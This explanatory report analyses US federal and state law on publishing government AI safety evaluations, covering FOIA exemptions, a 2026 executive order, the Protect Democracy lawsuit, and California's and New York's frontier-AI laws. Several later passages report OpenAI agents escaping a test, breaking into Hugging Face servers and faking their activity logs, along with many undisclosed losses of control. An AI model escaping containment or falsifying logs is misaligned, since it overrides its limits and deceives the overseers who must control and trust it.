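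In *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), the Supreme Court held that Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act does not protect documents that explain a decision the agency has already made. An internal memo also loses its protection if the agency expressly adopts it as its reasoning. Purely factual passages are harder to withhold than opinions, unless the two cannot be separated.

In *Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the government could withhold draft opinions in which its biologists found that a proposed environmental rule would threaten protected species. The biologists' superiors had not approved the drafts, and after the environmental regulator changed its proposal, the final opinion found no such threat. The government could keep the drafts secret even though they contained the biologists' last word on the earlier proposal. CAISI could likewise withhold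 a draft finding that a safeguard was inadequate if the developer fixed the safeguard before CAISI took a final position.

CAISI weakens its case for keeping the draft secret if it sends the draft to the developer. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat letters from Native American tribes as internal government documents, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. A developer has at least as much at stake, so it would be hard to call CAISI's feedback to it internal. Exemption 4 could still protect the company data in that feedback.

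### Classified information and foreseeable harm

Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. It could cover a threat model that draws on intelligence or a test that CAISI ran in a classified setting. Judges can review the classification but usually defer to the agency's prediction of harm.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires or allows an agency to withhold, as long as the statute is specific enough. The export-control rule and the ban on disclosing a research partner's secrets both qualify. The D.C. Circuit found the Trade Secrets Act too broad to qualify.

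Since 2016, an agency has been allowed to withhold a record that fits an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. A general prediction that releasing internal criticism would make staff less candid is not enough. In *Reporters Committee v. FBI* (2021), the D.C. Circuit required a specific explanation of how releasing the particular documents would cause harm.

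Courts disagree about how this rule applies to business information. Judges in New York and Washington look for harm to the company's commercial interests, which brings back part of the test that *Argus Leader* abolished. A federal judge in California held that losing privacy is itself the harm. Under that reading, the rule adds almost nothing. The Department of Justice describes both approaches in its guide.

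### One passage from request to lawsuit

A finished CAISI report on a model already on sale might contain this passage: "In the developer's tests, its filter blocked 96 percent of dangerous requests. In our tests, it blocked 81 percent. We do not think the evidence supports the developer's low risk rating." The developer has published the rating but not the 96 percent figure.

If someone requests the report, the Commerce Department must consult the developer before releasing anything that Exemption 4 might cover. This duty comes from Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987. eCFR's *Confidential commercial information* sets out the department's procedure.

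| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The department tells the developer about the request | "Prompt", with no fixed number of days |
| The developer objects and explains why each passage qualifies for protection | 7 working days, or 10 with an extension |
| The department considers the objections | No separate limit, but FOIA normally requires an answer to the request within 20 working days |
| The department warns the developer that it will release a passage anyway | 7 working days before release, or 10 with an extension |
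| The developer asks a court to block the release | Before the release date; the case itself can take years |

If the developer misses the first deadline, the department treats it as having no objection. If it replies on time, its objection to the first sentence should succeed, because the 96 percent is its own private figure. It has little basis for objecting to the last sentence, which contains only CAISI's opinion and a public rating. The developer can't rely on Exemption 5, because the report is final and, in any case, only the government can invoke the protection for deliberations.

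The main dispute is over the 81 percent figure. CAISI would rely on the hearing-aid case and point out that its own staff ran the tests. The developer would answer that the staff used private details of the filter, and that an attacker could learn something about the filter's settings from the result. CAISI's argument is stronger if it tested the same product that customers use.

If the department decides to release the figure, the developer can bring a "reverse FOIA" lawsuit to block it. In *Chrysler v. Brown*, the carmaker sued to stop the government from releasing reports on the company's employment practices. The Supreme Court held that neither FOIA nor the Trade Secrets Act gives a company a right to sue. But a company can ask a court to overturn the decision to disclose under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, by arguing that disclosure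 would violate the Trade Secrets Act.

An agency that has documented its reasons is likely to win such a case. The company must show why the information should stay secret, and the judge normally looks only at the evidence the agency had when it decided. If the agency's prediction about the effects of release is as plausible as the company's, the agency wins, according to the Department of Justice's *Reverse FOIA*. But judges have permanently blocked releases where an agency dismissed a company's evidence without answering it, so CAISI would need to answer each objection in writing before it published.

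Even a weak lawsuit can delay release. In one of McDonnell Douglas's cases against NASA, a trial court ruled in 1997 and the D.C. Circuit reversed in 1999. The case ended in 2000 because the person who wanted the documents had withdrawn the request.

If the department refuses to release the figure, the person who requested it can sue. The department then has the burden of proof, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* explains, and the judge considers the question afresh. Requesters often sue because an agency has not responded. In September 2026, the advocacy group Protect Democracy (2026) told a court that two agencies had not acknowledged its requests and that a third had asked it to paste its letter into the body of an email.

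### Publishing without a request

CAISI could post this on its website without waiting for a request: "We have reviewed the developer's published risk assessment and do not think the evidence supports a low rating for cyber misuse." Federal law would permit the statement unless it revealed classified material or broke a binding promise, because it contains no private data and CAISI's opinion is not information it obtained from the company.

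The notice procedure applies to FOIA requests, so CAISI would not have to consult the developer about such a statement. It might consult the developer anyway, because companies have sometimes used reverse lawsuits to challenge disclosures that nobody had requested. A developer could sue over even one sentence, claiming that it revealed something from the confidential file.

The developer would find it hard to get money from the federal government for a reviewer's damaging opinion, because the government has not agreed to be sued for libel. The government is more likely to have to pay if it reveals the developer's data. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide studies, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation if it discloses trade secrets after guaranteeing their confidentiality by law.

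A short statement can also lead to demands for the documents behind it. If CAISI announced that it disagreed "for the reasons in our staff memo", it would probably lose Exemption 5 protection for the memo. It could avoid this by writing a separate public explanation, but its lawyers would then have to check every fact in it against the developer's file. Publishing nothing is easier for an official, who faces a criminal penalty for disclosing too much but none for staying silent.

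Like AISI, CAISI depends on voluntary access. If it won a lawsuit with a company, that company might stop sharing its models before release.

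## Why did the US government stop publishing its AI evaluations in 2026?

In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the AI models it tested, and it had not resumed by November. The secrecy laws that bind CAISI's staff did not require a complete halt. Press reports attribute the decision to fears that AI models could help attackers, and to a contest over which agencies should review the models. The administration has not explained the decision in any detail. It defended secrecy most fully in a lawsuit over related documents, where it relied more on national security than on companies' commercial secrets.

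### What Executive Order 14409 made secret

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", who would get it before everyone else.

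The order puts three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The order does not mention CAISI.

The order's rule on sharing results is unclear. The departments are to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must first consult other officials. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, understood this to mean that the director decides when sharing is appropriate. The wording better fits a narrower reading, in which the director decides which models are covered and the three departments decide what to share. CAISI does not decide under either reading, and the order does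 not provide for telling the public. A researcher who receives nothing cannot sue under the order, because it creates no enforceable rights.

Under the general rules for classified information, a new document that repeats such information must carry the same classification. If CAISI learned from the secret benchmark that a model was unusually good at breaking into networks, it could not publish that finding until an official with the right authority declassified it. But the order classifies only the benchmarking of cyber abilities. CAISI could have kept publishing results from its separate, unclassified tests, and from tests of whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, without breaching the order.

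The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the executive order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, which helps explain the secrecy. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) wrote that few people would object to the order's cybersecurity measures considered alone.

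### The instruction to CAISI

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies.

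The *Journal* linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons. It also described a dispute inside the government. The order was a win for Cairncross and for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials thought it gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. Both explanations could be true, since officials who worry about misuse may also want control of the testing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

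Nothing in this account suggests that developers asked for the halt. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

The order's 60-day deadline passed on 1 August, and the reports had not resumed in November. If officials meant to pause the reports only while they set up the new system, either the classified benchmark was late or their reason for the pause had changed.

### Questions from Congress

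Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's director of science and technology policy, on 26 June. In the letter, which the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released four days later, he supported the NSA's involvement and accepted that leading models could threaten national security. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and he pointed out that CAISI had warned American businesses away from the Chinese DeepSeek models by reporting on their security weaknesses. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

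That request would let the government withhold dangerous details. Budd's examples concern Chinese models, so the request doesn't resolve the hardest case, a report that contradicts an American company's risk assessment. Fewer people in Washington might defend such a report.

Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November carried by ABC News. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. It replied with a general statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

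### The centre moves closer to the White House

CAISI was in a weak position to resist. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and a successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST then also served as acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget.

In the autumn the government renamed the centre CAISSI. It then planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by the news site The Information. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre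 more attention and money.

The move could also make records harder for the public to obtain. FOIA covers some White House offices, including those of Cairncross and Kratsios, but not the president's immediate staff. A scientist's memo might therefore remain subject to FOIA only if the scientist had joined a covered office.

### A framework that only companies could read

Officials completed the voluntary framework by the order's deadline. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that it was finished but would not say what was in it, adding that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day several large technology companies went to Washington to review it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

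Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing, collects leaked details of the framework from reports by Axios. The framework reportedly covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but it does not clearly define those capabilities or what counts as a threat. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log access to it, and the developer's employees would have restricted access. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

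Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still evolving, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, called the decision disappointing. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026).

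Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer sees the government's findings before they become final, whether it can object to them, or whether anyone may publish them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That question matters to AISI, which temporarily lost early access to new models in September.

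### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent nearly identical FOIA requests to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls in the Commerce Department. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the government's legal authority. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies coordinate the repair of software flaws.

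The group asked the agencies to hurry. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it lacked resources. By the end of the month, none of them had produced a record.

On 1 September the group sued in the federal trial court in Washington. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that developers release new models every few weeks, so the rules for reviewing them could be out of date before an ordinary lawsuit ended. It also cites a 30 September deadline in Congress, when the law that protects companies sharing cybersecurity information was due to expire. The group asked the judge to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records by the end of that month. It said it did not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

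The two sides reached an agreement in September. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

- the framework's text;
- records given to AI companies that disclose the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE;
- documents identifying the trusted partners;
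- records identifying the legal authority for both programmes.

ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October. They had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. The index is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 D.C. Circuit decision. Requesters can hardly argue about the contents of a document they haven't seen, so the index gives them enough information to dispute each refusal without revealing the secret.

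| Records | Length | Exemptions claimed | Would companies' consent release them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 1 record, 7 pages | 1, 3 and 5 | No, because the government claims no business secret |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 1 record, 7 pages | 5 | No, for the same reason |
| Emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 28 records, 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 | No, because Exemption 1 would remain |

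FOIA Exemption 1 covers classified information, and Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. For Exemption 3, which covers information that other statutes exempt from disclosure, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under Exemption 5, it claimed the privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice.

The index lists nothing described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, but it shows that officials were approving trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework.

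### How strong are the government's grounds?

The government needs only one valid exemption for each passage, so Protect Democracy has to defeat all of them to obtain the framework.

In August the White House official described the framework as unclassified, which is hard to reconcile with the Exemption 1 claim. The executive order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Yet in October ONCD wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". Perhaps the official was wrong, or somebody classified the document later. Executive Order 13526, the general order on classification, allows an agency to classify a document after receiving a request for it, but only if a senior official takes part in the decision or directs it. The August meeting with companies could also weaken the government's case, especially if people without security clearances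 read the text.

Exemption 3 seems unlikely to cover the framework. The 2015 act protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, whereas the framework is a set of rules the government wrote for companies.

The Exemption 5 claim depends partly on whether the framework is final, because the privilege for internal deliberations does not normally protect settled policy. The White House official called the framework complete, but Forlini described companies reviewing a "current draft". Agencies can also use Exemption 5 to protect communications with the president and his close advisers, so Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own FOIA request, went too far in arguing that ONCD and the other agencies do not have executive privilege. The government would still have to explain how a document it showed to companies counts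 as a communication with the president or his close advisers.

The government has a much stronger case for withholding the draft executive order. The draft predates the final order by nine days and includes a discussion of legal authority with the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. But if the government can withhold the draft, the public may never learn which statute supports the framework, since the published order cites only the president's powers under "the Constitution and the laws".

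The government also said that it could not separate out and release any part of the 60 pages. That is a strong claim, because the framework's basic terms appear in a published order. If a passage only repeats the 30-day review period, for example, releasing it seems unlikely to harm anyone.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims as of 6 November. A judge can read the records in private before deciding, but courts usually defer to the government on national security.

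### Commercial secrets and security secrets

Of the 60 pages, 46 involve a claim of business confidentiality, always alongside at least one other ground. The government says it derived the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes. A developer might want to hide the list because a rival could use it to poach customers, while the government might worry that a foreign spy agency could learn which organisations hold a powerful model that nobody else has. The developer can waive its own objection but not the government's.

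The executive order classifies the benchmark to protect the country. It also requires "appropriate confidentiality" and nondisclosure terms in the framework to protect developers that share their models.

Classification can also leave the public with the developer's assessment of a model but not the government's. The government may classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. If a developer publishes a low rating for its model's cyber risk and the secret benchmark indicates a high one, the developer's rating stays on its website, but the reviewer may not reveal the result that contradicts it. The developer's staff could not lawfully publish that result either, even if the developer learned of it and wanted to.

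Protect Democracy's lawsuit does not settle whether the government may withhold an evaluation, because the group asked for the rules and the names of the participants, not test results. It also did not sue NIST, which houses the centre.

### Can the government publish conclusions without helping attackers?

Detailed test results can help attackers even without describing a failed safeguard. For example, a report that compares models on each stage of a network break-in would help a criminal choose which one to use. That is a good reason to keep parts of an evaluation secret.

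Critics reply that the government can separate its methods from its conclusions. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but said "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." He was discussing the framework, but the same distinction applies to evaluations. The government could say that its tests support a higher cyber-risk rating than the one the developer published without giving instructions for an attack.

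Even that sentence might help criminals decide which model to seek out. This is a serious concern for an unreleased model that somebody could steal, or for an open model that its developer cannot recall. It is less serious for a closed model whose developer already advertises the model's skill at finding software flaws.

AISI reported promptly on the first Mythos model in April, which suggests that publication is possible. Two months later, worries about Mythos reportedly contributed to the US halt. AISI publishes only selected findings, so it may have withheld the most dangerous ones, but it did not have to withhold everything.

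Protect Democracy argues that publishing details of AI attacks helps others prevent similar ones, and gives an example from the private sector. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. The comparison with government evaluations is limited because the investigators had OpenAI's cooperation and were describing an attack that was already over.

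The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety testing, where a federal agency crashes vehicles into walls and publishes the data. The agency can publish far more than an AI tester could, because crash data does not help anyone cause a crash. But car buyers can use a safety rating without seeing the raw data, and CAISI could publish similar ratings based on unclassified tests. NIST still describes unclassified testing as the centre's job.

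## What may California and New York publish from developers' reports?

California requires the largest AI developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and New York will require the same from January 2027. Neither state has to publish its own view of those assessments. California's annual report must be anonymized and covers only serious incidents, so it is poorly suited to disagreeing with a named developer. New York's annual report may include anything its office considers relevant to safety, but the first is not due until 2028. A state is more likely to make a disagreement public in court, as California did when it sued OpenAI in November 2026.

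### Two similar laws, one in force

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the state code, as reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

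Both laws apply to "frontier" models, whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York law doesn't cover companies that only build on somebody else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The laws address "catastrophic" risk, meaning the risk of a single incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, for example by helping somebody make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

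Congress could override both laws but had not done so by mid-November 2026. A bipartisan House draft from June would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A comprehensive bill was still before Congress on 16 November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

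SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If such a contract forbade a developer to mention CAISI's tests, the developer could argue that SB 53 does not require it to mention them. The argument would fail if the developer's agreement with CAISI was a memorandum rather than a contract.

### What the public gets, and what only the state gets

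The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk across its models. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising the risk assessments for that model, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer does not have to report what the evaluators concluded. It could write that an outside body tested the model and leave out that the body disagreed with the developer's rating, as long as the omission did not make the report misleading.

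The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of this. The two laws differ more in what developers send to the state.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Office that receives reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts |
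| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
| State's annual report | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for a developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

"Internal use" means a developer's own staff or systems use a model, often before the public can buy it. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that lawmakers removed risk assessments of internal use from SB 53's public disclosure rules late in drafting. Developers now submit summaries of these assessments through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

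In California, internal-use summaries, incident reports and reports from employees who raise concerns are exempt from the state's Public Records Act. For incident reports, the exemption only allows the emergency office to refuse requests for them. The office may still send them to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government after it has "strongly" considered trade secrets and security. The summaries get more protection because the office must limit access to staff with a "specific need to know", which amounts to a confidentiality duty.

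New York has similar exemptions, though its office may also share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies. The exemption for these summaries appears to cite the wrong section. It refers to internal-use reports made under section 1421, but developers submit them under section 1422. Someone requesting a summary could argue that the exemption doesn't cover it, but a court would probably read the exemption as lawmakers intended, since the Act tells the office to let developers submit the summaries "confidentially".

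These exemptions cover what companies and employees send in, but do not mention what officials write about it. If a California official wrote in a note that a summary did not support its conclusion, the office would need another exemption to withhold the note, or would have to argue that releasing it would reveal the summary.

When a developer releases a model, neither law requires it to send the state the full risk assessment behind the published summary. An official who disputed the developer's rating of a public model would therefore usually reveal no secrets.

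### The developer's own redactions

Developers in both states may black out parts of what they publish when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and justify removing it, as far as the reasons for removing it allow. They must keep the full text for five years.

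A developer might write, "We have removed the filter's success rate because attackers could use it to estimate how many attempts they need." A critic can dispute that reason, whereas in the EU a developer justifies its confidentiality claims to the Commission, not to the public.

Nobody approves a developer's redactions in advance, and neither law gives the state office a procedure for overruling them. The duty to explain also covers only redactions, so a developer can leave an awkward test out of its transparency report, which is a summary it writes itself, without having to justify the omission. Each state's attorney general, who enforces that state's law in court, could argue that such a summary does not comply, but would first have to know about the test.

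### Could an annual report reveal a disagreement?

From January 2027, California's emergency office must give the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report may not compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It does not have to cover the internal-use summaries, so it has no obvious place for a judgement that one of them was inadequate. The attorney general must produce a similar report about employees' disclosures, starting the same month.

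The first incident report may be nearly empty. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury, or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth occurs when a model, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

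That judgement is debatable. Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, describe the test as a test of hacking ability, so it was not obviously designed to provoke deception. METR later reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, but it did so 16 days after Snow spoke, and the attorney general would still have to show the higher catastrophic risk. Snow's remark also shows that a California official can give a view on a named company's incident in an open hearing, at least when the company has already disclosed it.

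The office could never learn of some incidents, because SB 53 lets it accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule even if that rule does not require developers to tell California anything. New York has the same option but requires copies of the reports.

### The small-numbers problem

It is hard to keep developers anonymous when the group is small. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four advocacy groups, applies the label "Frontier AI Companies" to just five: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The legal definition may cover a few more. In New York, the office must publish a list of the large developers that have registered with it, so readers will know which companies are in the group.

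Suppose the list has five names and the office writes, "One of the five risk assessments was inadequate." An outsider with no other information gives each company a 1 in 5 chance of having failed. A company that knows its own assessment passed can rule itself out, which leaves four. The companies that passed have a good reason to tell their customers. Once three have done so, the chance for each remaining company is 1 in 2, and if a fourth does, outsiders can identify the one that failed.

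Replacing "one" with "some" barely helps. After three announcements, readers would suspect both remaining companies, possibly unfairly, and after four they would still know which company it was. Details make the company easier to identify. A mention of "an attack on a model-hosting platform in July" would immediately point to OpenAI.

The office can avoid all this by not saying how many companies a finding applies to. "Developers often base low cyber-risk ratings on too few test runs" identifies nobody, but like the summary of AISI's trends report, it does not show buyers which models are affected. An official worried about breaching anonymity will tend to choose this kind of sentence, even if the law allows more detail.

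New York's law allows more. The office's annual report must include anonymised information about incidents, but a separate item covers "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety", which need not be anonymised. Under that item, the office could write, "We do not think Company A's published assessment supports its low rating." It still could not disclose trade secrets or compromise security, and Company A could object more strongly if the criticism concerned an internal-use summary that it had submitted in confidence. For a published assessment, the office has as clear a permission to disagree with a named company as any that the AI Office, AISI or CAISI has under the laws that govern them.

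### Does either office have to judge the assessments?

Permission to publish a disagreement with a developer's risk assessment is useful only if someone has evaluated the assessment and disagrees with it. California's emergency office must "review" incident reports, but SB 53 does not require it to evaluate the quality of developers' risk assessments. For the internal-use summaries, the office only has to provide a way to submit them and keep them secure. The law sets no standard for an adequate assessment and gives the office no power to send one back.

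The New York office has somewhat more scope. It can make regulations, including new reporting and publication requirements for developers, so it could ask for the evidence behind a rating. But the Act does not require the office to evaluate that evidence, or expressly allow it to reject an assessment. The Act's provision that developers "shall be assessed" refers to the fees they pay towards the office's costs.

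Before they sue, the attorneys general mostly have to judge whether a developer broke its own framework, for which they can seek a penalty, rather than whether its testing was adequate. If the framework calls for 20 test runs and the developer carries out 20, it has complied, even if any competent reviewer would have wanted 200.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required yearly third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An office that cannot tell whether developers are complying is unlikely to have detailed objections to their reasoning. OpenAI asked California to toughen the law that same month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the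 AI law it once fought*.

### False statements and open court

Both laws forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. They exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects most honest disagreements. For example, a developer that calls a risk low when a state expert would call it moderate has not broken the law if its view was reasonable. An attorney general who thinks the view was unreasonable and sues has to explain why in the complaint, which is normally public.

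Under SB 53, a private group can publicise a complaint, but only the attorney general can seek penalties. In February 2026 a private watchdog alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint argues that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its experimental models under strict control. It also reveals that the company told Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's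 *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The court has not ruled on these allegations. Barmann reports that an OpenAI spokesman said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Bonta could also publish only what he had obtained. His complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

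Private groups can bring unfair-competition claims in California too, as the suit against the five companies shows. They might try to base one on a breach of SB 53, but a judge could decide that lawmakers meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general. The RAISE Act explicitly states that it gives private parties no right to sue over violations.

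## When government and developer disagreed, what did the public learn?

Government reviewers have published many findings about named AI models, some of them unflattering, and have contradicted developers' claims about how capable a model is. But in the government reports discussed here, no reviewer writes that a developer's conclusion about risk is wrong. The clearest public disagreement with a developer's risk assessment comes from METR, the private research organisation that also investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

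### From anonymous results to named models

The UK institute's first published results did not name the models it tested. In May 2024 it reported that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a safeguard, worked on several publicly available models, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). It had also tested one model before release, which it did not name either. Readers therefore could not compare the findings with any company's own account, even for the publicly available models.

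That changed in late 2024, when AISI and its American counterpart, which later became CAISI, published joint test results under the models' names. They had tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results in November and December, according to AISI's list of its posts. The table covers the main cases since then, with the anonymous results of May 2024 for comparison. "Risk conclusion" means the developer's overall judgement of how dangerous its model is.

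| Reviewer and model | Access | Who published | Risk conclusion addressed? | Disagreement stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, unnamed models, May 2024 | Public models | AISI | No | No |
| AISI, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's new model | AISI | No | No |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Public weights | CAISI | No | Yes, about capability |
| Commerce Department, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Models already released | Anthropic announced the effect of the order | Only through a reference to national security | Implied by the order |
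| CAISI, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Public weights | CAISI | No | Yes, about capability |
| AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3, July 2026 | Released model, weights not yet public | Both reviewers | No | No |
| AISI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Developers' cyber filters switched off | AISI | No | No |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Before release | OpenAI, then AISI | Not directly | No, but the findings conflict with OpenAI's |
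| METR, Anthropic's risk report, May 2026 | Unpublished documents and answers | METR | Yes | Yes, about the evidence |

### AISI's results for Anthropic's Mythos models

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model so dangerous that it started an initiative costing more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics said the company was exaggerating, a claim that a government tester was well placed to judge.

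AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* contains findings that either side could cite. The model solved 73 percent of expert-level tasks that required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of data. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

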